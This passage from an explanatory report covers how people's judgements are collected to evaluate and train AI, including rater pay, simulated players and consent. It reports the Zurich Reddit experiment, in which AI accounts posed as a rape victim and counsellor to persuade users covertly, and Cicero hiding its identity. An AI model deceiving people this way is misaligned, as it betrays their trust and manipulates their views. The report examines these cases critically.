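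Yupp, which opened to the public in June 2025, tried to build a similar business while rewarding its users. A visitor spent credits to put a question to several chatbots at once and earned credits by rating the answers, with more for better feedback. Later that year, some users could turn their credits into money. The Tom's Guide article *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* described the site as "part chatbot playground, part paid survey site". More than 1.3 million people signed up, and several AI laboratories paid for the data. On 31 March 2026, Yupp announced it was closing.

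Yupp still had money when it closed, which suggests that paying voters did not ruin it. Infinity Compliance quotes the founder, Pankaj Gupta, saying that Yupp would "return the remaining money to our investors". Investors had put in $33 million, about $25 for each person who signed up. The trouble seems to have been with the laboratories that were supposed to buy the judgements.

Nico gives three reasons in *Paid to use AI*. Developers had moved from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks, so comparing answers side by side mattered less. Laboratories were spending more on specialists and less on the general public. Most people also enjoy comparing eight answers once, but after that they want one system that works.

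The shift towards specialists clearly helps explain why Yupp closed. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* estimates that Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and judge material for AI developers, had annualised revenue of $2 billion in June 2026, twenty times Arena's. But Arena's revenue more than tripled in the half-year in which Yupp closed, which shows that laboratories were still buying ordinary people's votes. Sacra also estimates that Design Arena, another free voting site, reached $60 million in July. Arena had a two-year start and a ranking that the industry already followed, which a new company could not gain by paying voters. Arena and Yupp differed in so many other ways that comparing them gives little evidence about whether paying voters helps or hurts.

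Sites that pay for votes have more need to check them than sites that don't pay. A Yupp user could earn credits by clicking quickly, while a visitor to Arena gains nothing from a careless vote. Yupp tied the reward to the quality of the feedback, but quality is hard to check in matters of taste.

### When a machine can take a person's place

A developer can avoid paying people altogether if a model can judge well enough. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch for User Experience*, tested this on chatbot-driven game characters, such as Zelda and Sun Wukong. They gave GPT-4o 240 invented identities with different personalities and tastes in games. Each simulated player talked to eight characters, commented as it went along, filled in surveys and gave an interview. The researchers also paid people to try one character each:

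| Players | Number | Cost per player | Cost per insight | Average fidelity score (out of 5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated | 240 | $0.28 | $6.03 | 3.0 |
| Recruited on Prolific | 20 | $20.50 | $31.53 | 3.9 |
| Local students | 10 | $40.00 | $33.33 | 4.1 |

An insight here is a finding a designer could use, such as that players feel lost without guidance. The costs imply that the ten students produced 12 insights and all 240 simulated players together produced 11. The simulation was about five times cheaper per insight, but at least 73 times cheaper per player. These costs leave out the researchers' time. Recruiting and running the study took about 29 hours for the simulated players and 16 for the students, although a computer can do most of the simulation work unattended.

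The fidelity score measures how closely a group's behaviour and insights matched those of real players, using lists compiled with three game developers. It slightly overstates the people's fidelity, because the students' own transcripts and insights formed part of the standard. The developers found the simulated players' insights about as useful as the people's.

The simulated players' personalities are a more serious weakness. GPT-4o rarely gave its characters unattractive traits, so the researchers had to redefine the scale to get a balanced group, and counted a simulated player as having low openness to new experience if it scored below 4.69 out of 5. A panel like this may catch a confusing instruction, but it is a poor guide to how an impatient or hostile player will react. Liu and colleagues recommend using one for early prototypes and testing with people afterwards.

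Better models have since made automatic testing more accurate. In *GameAnything*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to add content to existing games, for example by turning a film clip into something playable. Their evaluator first checks that the game still runs. It then replays the actions the developing agent submitted, sends another agent to explore the game for up to 40 actions, and scores the result against a written list of requirements.

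The evaluator's scores on 40 games had a correlation of 0.87 with people's scores, and both ranked six AI models in the same order. With only 40 games, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.93. The list of requirements also accounts for much of the agreement. It breaks "is this a good addition?" into smaller questions, such as whether a character exists and whether a rule works, but not whether the game is fun. People revised these questions several times before the test.

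AI judges do much worse when there is no such list. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it, so more capable models are evidently not always better judges.

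A developer doesn't have to choose between people and machines, because a machine can score everything while people score a random sample. The sample then corrects the machine:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{h} + b\,(\bar{m}_{\text{all}} - \bar{m}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the people's average score on the sample, $\bar{m}_{\text{sample}}$ is the machine's average on the same items and $\bar{m}_{\text{all}}$ is its average on all items. The factor $b$ is how much people's scores tend to rise when the machine's score rises by one point. If the sampled items are unusually good, the machine's average will be higher on the sample than on all items, and the formula will lower the estimate.

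The saving depends on the correlation $r$ between the human and machine scores. If the machine has scored far more items than the people have, each human judgement is as informative as about $1/(1-r^2)$ judgements without the machine. At a correlation of 0.87, 100 human judgements are as informative as about 410. Agreement of 60 per cent on balanced pairs corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2, so 100 judgements are as informative as 104, which hardly justifies setting up the machine.

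The developer has to keep measuring the correlation on its own product, because over-optimising against the AI judge would lower the correlation while raising the scores.

### What the judges earn

Raters usually earn less per hour than the hourly rate budgeted for them. On Mechanical Turk, the 2,676 workers in one set of records from the 2010s, covering 3.8 million tasks, earned a median of about $2 an hour. Only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25, the US minimum wage. The average customer paid more than $11 an hour.

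Both figures can be right, because the customers who paid badly posted far more of the work. Workers also spent unpaid time searching for tasks, doing work that customers rejected and starting tasks they never submitted. In the invented budget above, a rater earns $2.50 for ten minutes, or $15 an hour. If finding the task takes another five minutes and the studio rejects one submission in ten, the rater earns $9 an hour. A developer can raise that figure without paying more per task, for example by offering several tasks in a row to people who already passed the screening.

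*Amazon's 'Artificial Artificial Intelligence' Is Being Eaten by AI* (Wright, 2026) reports that tasks on Mechanical Turk still paid between one cent and a few dollars each in July 2026, but that the site would stop accepting new customers at the end of that month. Existing customers could stay, and Amazon planned no new features. Workers will probably see fewer tasks, so they may spend even more of their time searching for them.

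Researchers elsewhere pay much more. Liu and colleagues paid people on Prolific $20.50 for an hour's session in 2025 and local students the equivalent of $32 an hour. These rates cover only the session, not any time a Prolific worker may have spent waiting for one.

Specialists cost even more. When Mercor raised money in October 2025, it said that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. At that rate, one judgement from a lawyer who takes 20 minutes to compare two contracts costs about $28, before Mercor adds its own charge. That is expensive for a matter of taste, where a lawyer's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's, but it may be the cheapest way to get a usable judgement of a contract, because judgements from people who can't spot a dangerous clause would have to be discarded.

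Most raters are self-employed, so they have no guaranteed hours, and a customer or website can refuse payment or close an account with little explanation. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, changes some of this. It covers people working in the EU, including entirely online, for platforms that use automated systems to organise paid work. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

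Some of the directive's rules also protect self-employed raters. A person, not a program, must decide to close an account, and a platform that uses an automated system to refuse payment must give its reasons in writing. The directive sets no minimum rate for people who remain self-employed. It also applies only to paid work, so it doesn't cover people who supply the same judgements by playing a game.

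### Whether unpaid play is exploited labour

Techdirt's brief criticism of the ESP Game has become more serious now that unpaid votes support companies worth billions. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, wrote in support of Yupp that human feedback to AI companies is "largely uncredited, unrewarded" and that contributors never see how it shapes later models. The usual reply is that players get an enjoyable game and users get a free service, so both sides gain.

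The charge of exploitation holds only if the terms are unfair. It isn't enough that the judgements are valuable, because a diner who recommends a restaurant to friends also creates value for the owner, and nobody calls that exploitation. The terms might be unfair because the company keeps an unreasonable share of the value, for example, or because people give more than they would if they understood what they were giving.

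If Arena divided a full year of revenue at its June rate among 10 million users, each would receive only about $10, before subtracting Arena's own costs. Free use of the leading chatbots is plausibly worth more than that to most users. The average LIGHT player contributed only three short conversations.

The argument is much stronger for the few people who contribute a great deal. The 33 most active players of the ESP Game each spent more than 40 hours on it, worth about $300 at the US minimum wage. They presumably enjoyed it, but a company that depends heavily on such people gets something close to a part-time employee's work without paying for it.

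The reply also requires that people come for the game or the service itself, and that collecting their judgements not make it much worse. In the Tron experiment, players sometimes had to face untested agents, many of them presumably dull, so the research made the game less fun for them. LIGHT's continue rates suggest that most players thought another conversation worth having, although the badges and leaderboard may have kept some people playing after they stopped enjoying the conversations. Players who don't know that anyone is collecting their judgements can still enjoy the game, but they have not agreed to provide judgements in return for that enjoyment.

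In some cases, paying everyone would answer the criticism at a modest cost. If each LIGHT conversation took five minutes, the average player spent about 16 minutes in the game. Paying for that time at the US minimum wage would have cost just under $2 per player, or about $26,000 for all 13,188 players. But the payments would have made the continue rate less informative, because some players would have stayed for the money.

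Developers can give something back without paying for each judgement. Shuster and colleagues released the players' dialogue publicly so that other researchers could use it. A company could tell users what their feedback has changed, or give those who contribute most a share of the revenue that doesn't depend on their next vote. Few developers seem to have thought much about what they give back. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026) reports a review, done with eBay, of the feedback tools that companies offer their users. The tools were often hard to find, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what users would get out of giving feedback.

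## Telling people and asking their permission

A badge, a free service or a share of the revenue can make an evaluation fairer, but the developer still needs people's informed consent to use what they contribute. Informed consent means that a person agrees freely, knows what will happen, and can refuse or withdraw. The US rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, normally require researchers to explain, among other things, the purpose of the study, how long it takes, the foreseeable risks and benefits, how they will protect the records, and the right to stop at any time without penalty.

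### When an ethics board has to approve a test

An ethics board is a committee that reviews the plan for a study before the study starts and can ask for changes or refuse approval. US universities call theirs institutional review boards. Under the Common Rule, a board must review most federally funded research on people. The rule defines "research" as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. Many universities hold all their research on people to the same standard.

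Much product testing never reaches a board because it falls outside this definition. A company that runs an A/B test to pick the next version of its chatbot is making a business decision, usually with its own money. A university team running the same test to find out what makes chatbots engaging would normally have to ask its board, even though users would experience the same thing. It is harder to tell whether a test meets the definition when the company later publishes what it learned, as Meta did with its AI characters.

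Games and websites also fit badly into an ethics review system built for laboratories and hospitals. Schrier (2021), in *The Ethics of Citizen Science and Knowledge Games*, reviewed the literature on games that collect scientific data and found it unclear whether ethics boards always check them. Some projects in an earlier study collected information that could identify people but had no consent procedure. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9 per cent of papers using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or a similar term.

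A board can also waive the consent requirement. Under the Common Rule, it must find that the risk is minimal, that the study would not be practicable otherwise, and that the waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must tell people afterwards. A company can ask itself the same questions even when no law requires it to.

### Agreeing before the game starts

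The simplest time to ask players for permission is when they arrive. Players entering the role-playing game LIGHT had to agree that the researchers could use the game data and release it publicly for research. Shuster and colleagues urged players to stay in character and, in the terms, told them not to share personal details. The released data contained players' messages but no other information about them.

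This is a good notice because it covered what people were least likely to expect, that strangers would be able to read their conversations. The game's design also helped people follow the instructions, because someone playing a medieval thief has little reason to mention a real address, while someone asking a chatbot for help with a letter may have to.

A player who agreed to the use of "game data" might understand that other people could read the messages but not realise that leaving the game counted as a vote against the chatbot. One more sentence would have explained this, but some players might then have kept playing to be polite.

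### Agreeing to a licence

Players of the online combat game *Bleeding Edge* gave much vaguer permission. *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft used recordings of these players' games to train WHAM, also known as Muse, a model that generates game images and controller actions. WHAM learned to imitate play rather than to predict people's judgements, but its training raises the same question of permission.

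The recordings came from 60,986 matches between September 2020 and October 2022 and totalled more than seven years of play. An end-user licence, which people accept before using software, covered the collection. Microsoft also had a data-sharing agreement with the game's studio, Ninja Theory, and approval from its own review board. To protect the players, Xbox user IDs were removed from the data before the researchers worked with it.

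The same paper reports interviews with 27 people who make games for a living. They gave informed consent to a 90-minute session and received invitations to technical talks or a £40 voucher as thanks. Part of the difference is reasonable, because an interview records someone's opinions in their own words, while a recording of a video game fight reveals very little about the player.

Even so, the players' agreement is weak evidence that they knew how their matches would be used. Someone who accepted a game's licence in 2020 could have expected the studio to study matches to fix bugs or balance the characters, but had little reason to expect a model that could generate the game itself. The review board's attention to the players' interests is valuable, but a board can only judge whether a use is acceptable and can't consent on a player's behalf.

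### Opponents who turn out to be programs

In some tests, the developer wants to hide the agent's identity. Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. From August to October 2022, it played 40 games against 82 people on the website webDiplomacy, sending an average of 130 messages per game, according to Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY*.

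What these people knew, and when, is set out by Meta's Diplomacy team (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*:

1. **Before the games:** The website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes let them play against AI agents.
2. **During the games:** Nobody told the players that one of their opponents in that particular game was a program.
3. **After the experiment:** The team told everyone who had played against Cicero, asked for consent to publish their exchanges with it, and gave them ways to contact the researchers.

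The team did not tell players during the game that Cicero was a program, because it wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and expected people to treat a known program differently. In earlier experiments without messages, several players said they had tried to work out which opponent was the program so they could attack it. Success in Diplomacy depends on alliances, so if players had known, the results would have reflected their feelings about AI more than Cicero's skill.

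The players who opted in to facing AlphaStar on the StarCraft ladder made a clearer choice than Cicero's players did. Cicero's players had some warning from a notice on a website, though that is easier to miss. They also kept the most sensitive decision, whether to publish what they had written.

Cicero had also learned from about 12.9 million messages in 40,408 earlier games on webDiplomacy. Before sharing them, the site removed users' identities and ran software to delete personal details. In 100 games that people also checked by hand, the software caught every personal detail they found. The team kept the messages private, unlike those from LIGHT. This was sensible because Diplomacy players had written them to one another, not for a public collection.

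### A secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich gave no notice at all. Their experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user who finds a reply persuasive awards it a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, AI-run accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and the deltas served as the AI's score. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the procedure:

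1. A program chose suitable posts and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of reply.
2. For "generic" replies, the AI models saw only the post. For "personalised" ones, they also received the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. A third model wrote "community aligned" replies after training on comments that had earned deltas in the past.
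3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose the best through a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes, so that it wouldn't appear suspiciously fast.

Personalised replies earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent and community-aligned ones 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for comments by people. These results cover only 478 posts because the researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared from the forum. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no clear difference to how often replies earned deltas, since the margins of error for personalised and generic replies overlapped almost completely.

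The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen. Other critics worried that people would stop trusting the forum if they couldn't tell whether they were talking to a person.

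The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but defended the study. They argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment, that people on the forum ask others to challenge their views, and that society needed to know how persuasive AI is. These are serious arguments. Earlier studies had mostly used paid volunteers who knew researchers were watching them, so it was unclear whether their results applied to ordinary life.

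The university's ethics committee had approved the study. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee had warned that the project would be exceptionally challenging and had recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. The researchers did not follow the recommendations, according to Retraction Watch. Afterwards, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but maintained that the risks had been minimal and the findings important. The researchers then decided not to publish. Swissinfo reports that the committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

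Both Cicero and the Zurich accounts concealed that they were programs, but they differed in almost everything else:

| | Cicero | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Notice beforehand | General notice on the website | None |
| Role of the site | Supplied data and gave the program access | Neither Reddit nor the moderators knew |
| Personal details | Software removed them | A model guessed them for one group |
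| False statements | About plans in a game where players expect bluffing | About rape, race and professional experience |
| What was at stake | The result of a board game | People's real opinions and their trust in the forum |

False identities are a separate problem from undisclosed AI. An account can argue about teachers' pay without inventing a traumatic past, and the Zurich researchers could have banned false identities without revealing that a program was writing. A ban would have made the deception much less serious, though it would not have solved the problem of consent.

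### Judgements people don't know they are giving

People who know they are taking part in a study can also reveal more than they intend. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could use people's mouse movements and gaze to tell which of two chatbot answers they preferred. The researchers recruited paid workers on Mechanical Turk. About ten times a second, they recorded the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where each person was looking. After quality checks, they kept data from 59 people and 1,336 tasks.

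A reward model that was given only the text of the two answers predicted people's choices 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. A model using the mouse and eye data was right 64 per cent of the time. Without the eye data, accuracy was still 63 per cent, largely because people have to scroll through long answers with the mouse and tend to read more of the one they like.

The researchers then trained eight small language models on the predictions, and an AI judge scored their answers out of 10. Training on predictions from mouse movements raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text and 0.11 for people's stated choices. The comparison with stated choices isn't quite fair, because the researchers used a slightly different training method for them. But the result gives companies a reason to be interested in movements that users don't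 think of as feedback.

The participants consented, and a review board approved the study. The researchers saved no video and removed the workers' IDs before releasing the data. They still warn that their work may encourage companies to track people without asking. The risk is greater for mouse movements, which are more useful than eye movements and easier to collect in secret. A browser asks for permission before a website can turn on a webcam, but it lets any website follow the pointer.

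Mouse movements that predict taste with 63 per cent accuracy are weak evidence of any one person's taste. A company with millions of users can average out the errors, but those users can't withhold an opinion by simply not pressing a rating button. A notice that mentions only "ratings and feedback" would not lead them to expect that their mouse movements are used this way.

### When the data changes hands

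A company can describe its plans honestly and then lose control of the data. Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for auction. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected to the transfer of users' chats.

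More than 21 million US accounts were involved, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to a press release from California's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The attorneys general also argued that Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026).

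Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that an early bid of $10 million depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users again. US bankruptcy law lets a court approve a sale of personal data that breaks a company's earlier promise, once the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and held a hearing. A promise in a privacy policy is therefore weakest when the company runs out of money, which is also when its data is most likely to be sold to an outside buyer.

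In December, the same bidder won the platform with an offer of more than $32 million. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The sale still needed approval at a court hearing on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

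Leaving out the children's data is a real concession, but it can protect only the children the company can identify. The chats of a 14-year-old who registered as an adult may still be transferred. Adults who shared private matters with the old company also had no say in choosing the new one. The surest protection is for a developer to delete conversations once it no longer needs them, so that a buyer can't acquire them.

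### What the rules require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems to make sure people are told they are dealing with an AI, no later than the start of the first interaction. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Players expect the monsters in a game to be computer-controlled, for example, but may not expect it of an opponent with a human name who sends friendly messages.

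The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which might cover an experiment like Cicero. A studio that secretly tested a commercial bot on its customers would have a much weaker claim to the exemption. A general warning that some opponents may be programs might not satisfy Article 50, so a studio needs legal advice before running such a test in the EU.

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, applies when a company trains on chats that it can link to a person. The company can ask for consent or claim another legal ground, such as a "legitimate interest", if its need for the data is genuine and people's rights don't outweigh it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest could sometimes justify training an AI model. It told regulators to consider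 whether people could reasonably have expected their data to be used this way. People have a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interest, and a company that relies on consent must make it as easy to withdraw as to agree.

The main chatbot companies mostly offer an opt-out. These are the policies they published in 2025:

| Company | Training on personal users' chats | How to refuse |
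|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user refuses | Switch off a setting |
| Anthropic | Only if the user's setting allows it | Choose when signing up or change the setting later |
| Meta, in the EU | Yes, for adults' chats with its AI and their public posts | Submit an objection form |

OpenAI's help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* said that if a user pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company might train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. A user could easily think they were sharing only the answer they rated. Companies change these policies often, so a developer should keep a dated copy of what each person agreed to.

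### Taking a judgement back

Withdrawing from a test is fairly easy. A voting site, for example, can delete one person's votes and calculate the ranking again.

Withdrawing from training is much harder. Each example slightly changes a large number of values in the model, and later examples change the same values, so there is no separate piece to delete. The only sure way to remove one person's influence is to train again without their data. This may take a few hours for a small reward model, but it could cost many millions of dollars for a leading chatbot. A developer can reduce the cost by splitting the data into 20 parts and training a separate model on each, so that only one model has to be retrained after a withdrawal. But each model then learns from far less data, and the combined result is often worse.

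A judgement's influence can also pass from one model to the next. When Meta trained its AI characters in rounds, for example, an annotator's choice affected the reward model, then the next chatbot, and then the conversations used in the following round. Deleting the original choice would not change any of the later models.

For this reason, opt-outs usually apply only to future training. Under the terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, users who switched off training kept both their new and old chats out of later training runs. Models already trained on the old chats stayed the same.

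Protecting people's privacy can make withdrawal harder still. Without the Xbox IDs, Microsoft's researchers would have no obvious way to find one *Bleeding Edge* player's matches among the tens of thousands they hold. LIGHT's data is public, so other researchers may have downloaded copies that nobody can take back. A developer can partly address these problems by keeping new judgements out of training for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and telling people they can withdraw during that period. This right is more limited than withdrawing at any time, but the developer can honour it.

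### Whether terms of service are enough

People who think terms of service are enough point out that most evaluations require little of users. Choosing the funnier of two chatbot replies carries almost no risk, and reading a consent form would take longer than making the choice. They add that companies constantly change their products for everyone without asking, so it would be odd to require consent for giving a new version to a random tenth of users, which is more cautious and teaches the company more.

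Their critics reply that people who click "agree" often don't know what they have agreed to. Schrier notes that many people skip these agreements even when they want to know how a company will use their data. A 5,000-word agreement takes about 20 minutes to read, longer than many people spend on a free game. The purposes for which data is used can also change after people have agreed, as happened to Character.AI's users and may have happened to players of *Bleeding Edge*. In one study that Schrier cites, most participants in citizen science did not want their data shared with or sold to a company.

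The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), argues that people who take part in a study are doing the researchers a service, so they are entitled to know about the risks even when these are low. On this view, the Zurich committee's statement that the risks were minimal does not settle whether people should have been told. People on the forum objected to the deception itself, whether or not it had hurt them.

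The argument for relying on terms of service for consent is convincing for ordinary product tests, where people would expect the company to compare versions and nothing private leaves it. The argument fails when a test includes something that would make a fair number of people refuse if they knew. Hiding that an opponent is a program, guessing someone's ethnicity, and publishing their messages or selling them to another company can all have this effect. A developer who isn't sure can describe the test to 50 typical users and ask whether they would mind. If ten of them would, a line in the terms of service is not enough consent.

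A low average risk can also hide a serious risk to a few people. A slightly more flattering chatbot may do most people no harm, but the simulated users who wanted encouragement to take drugs show how a test could badly harm someone vulnerable. A person in distress may agree to anything, so the developer can't rely on consent alone and also has to decide whom to leave out of the test.

### Whether telling people spoils the measurement

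The Cicero and Zurich researchers argued that disclosure would have ruined their results. Labelling each AI message probably would have. But a developer can tell people in advance that a test is taking place, without saying which opponent or message is part of it, and explain the details afterwards.

US research rules already allow certain low-risk studies of adults to avoid full review even if they mislead participants about their purpose, provided that the participants agree beforehand to being misled. People can consent to a surprise without knowing what it is, as a magician's audience does.

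How much a general notice distorts the results depends partly on how often the program appears. Suppose a Diplomacy site tells everyone that one game in ten includes a program. A player has six opponents, so the chance that any particular one is the program is 1 in 60 before play begins. A player who attacks an opponent on a slight suspicion will nearly always be attacking a person and may lose a useful ally. If people know that every game includes a program, the chance is 1 in 6, and trying to identify the program is much more worthwhile.

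The developer can also check whether the notice has changed how people play, by seeing whether they form fewer alliances after it appears, even in games without a program. Withholding the details won't always prevent such a change, since most of the engineering students in the believability study guessed its purpose.

The Zurich researchers could have asked the moderators to announce that some replies over the next four months might come from an AI, and could have let people exclude their posts. Posters would probably have been more suspicious of every reply, so the AI's overall success rate would have been a poorer guide to how it performs when nobody suspects anything. The comparison between generic and personalised replies would have been affected much less, because the same suspicion would have applied to both. The researchers would have almost entirely lost the finding that nobody on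 the forum raised the possibility that the researchers' accounts were using AI.

The moderators might have refused, but they had worked with researchers before and told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help those who asked first. If they had refused, the researchers could still have used existing discussions. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, without experimenting on the forum's users. Such a test is less realistic, but researchers still need permission for a more realistic one, even when permission is hard to get.

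### What to tell people

A notice should be short enough to read before the first game or vote, with a link to the details. It should cover:

- **Who is asking:** the organisation running the test and how to contact it.
- **What their part is:** that their play, votes or chats will score an AI, train one, or both.
- **What it records:** including anything they may not think of as an answer, such as when they leave or how they move the mouse.
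- **Whether they may meet a program:** and, if the test has to hide which opponent it is, when they will find out.
- **Who else may get the data:** including the public, other companies and anyone who buys the business.
- **How to say no:** whether they can still play or use the service, and the last day on which they can withdraw.
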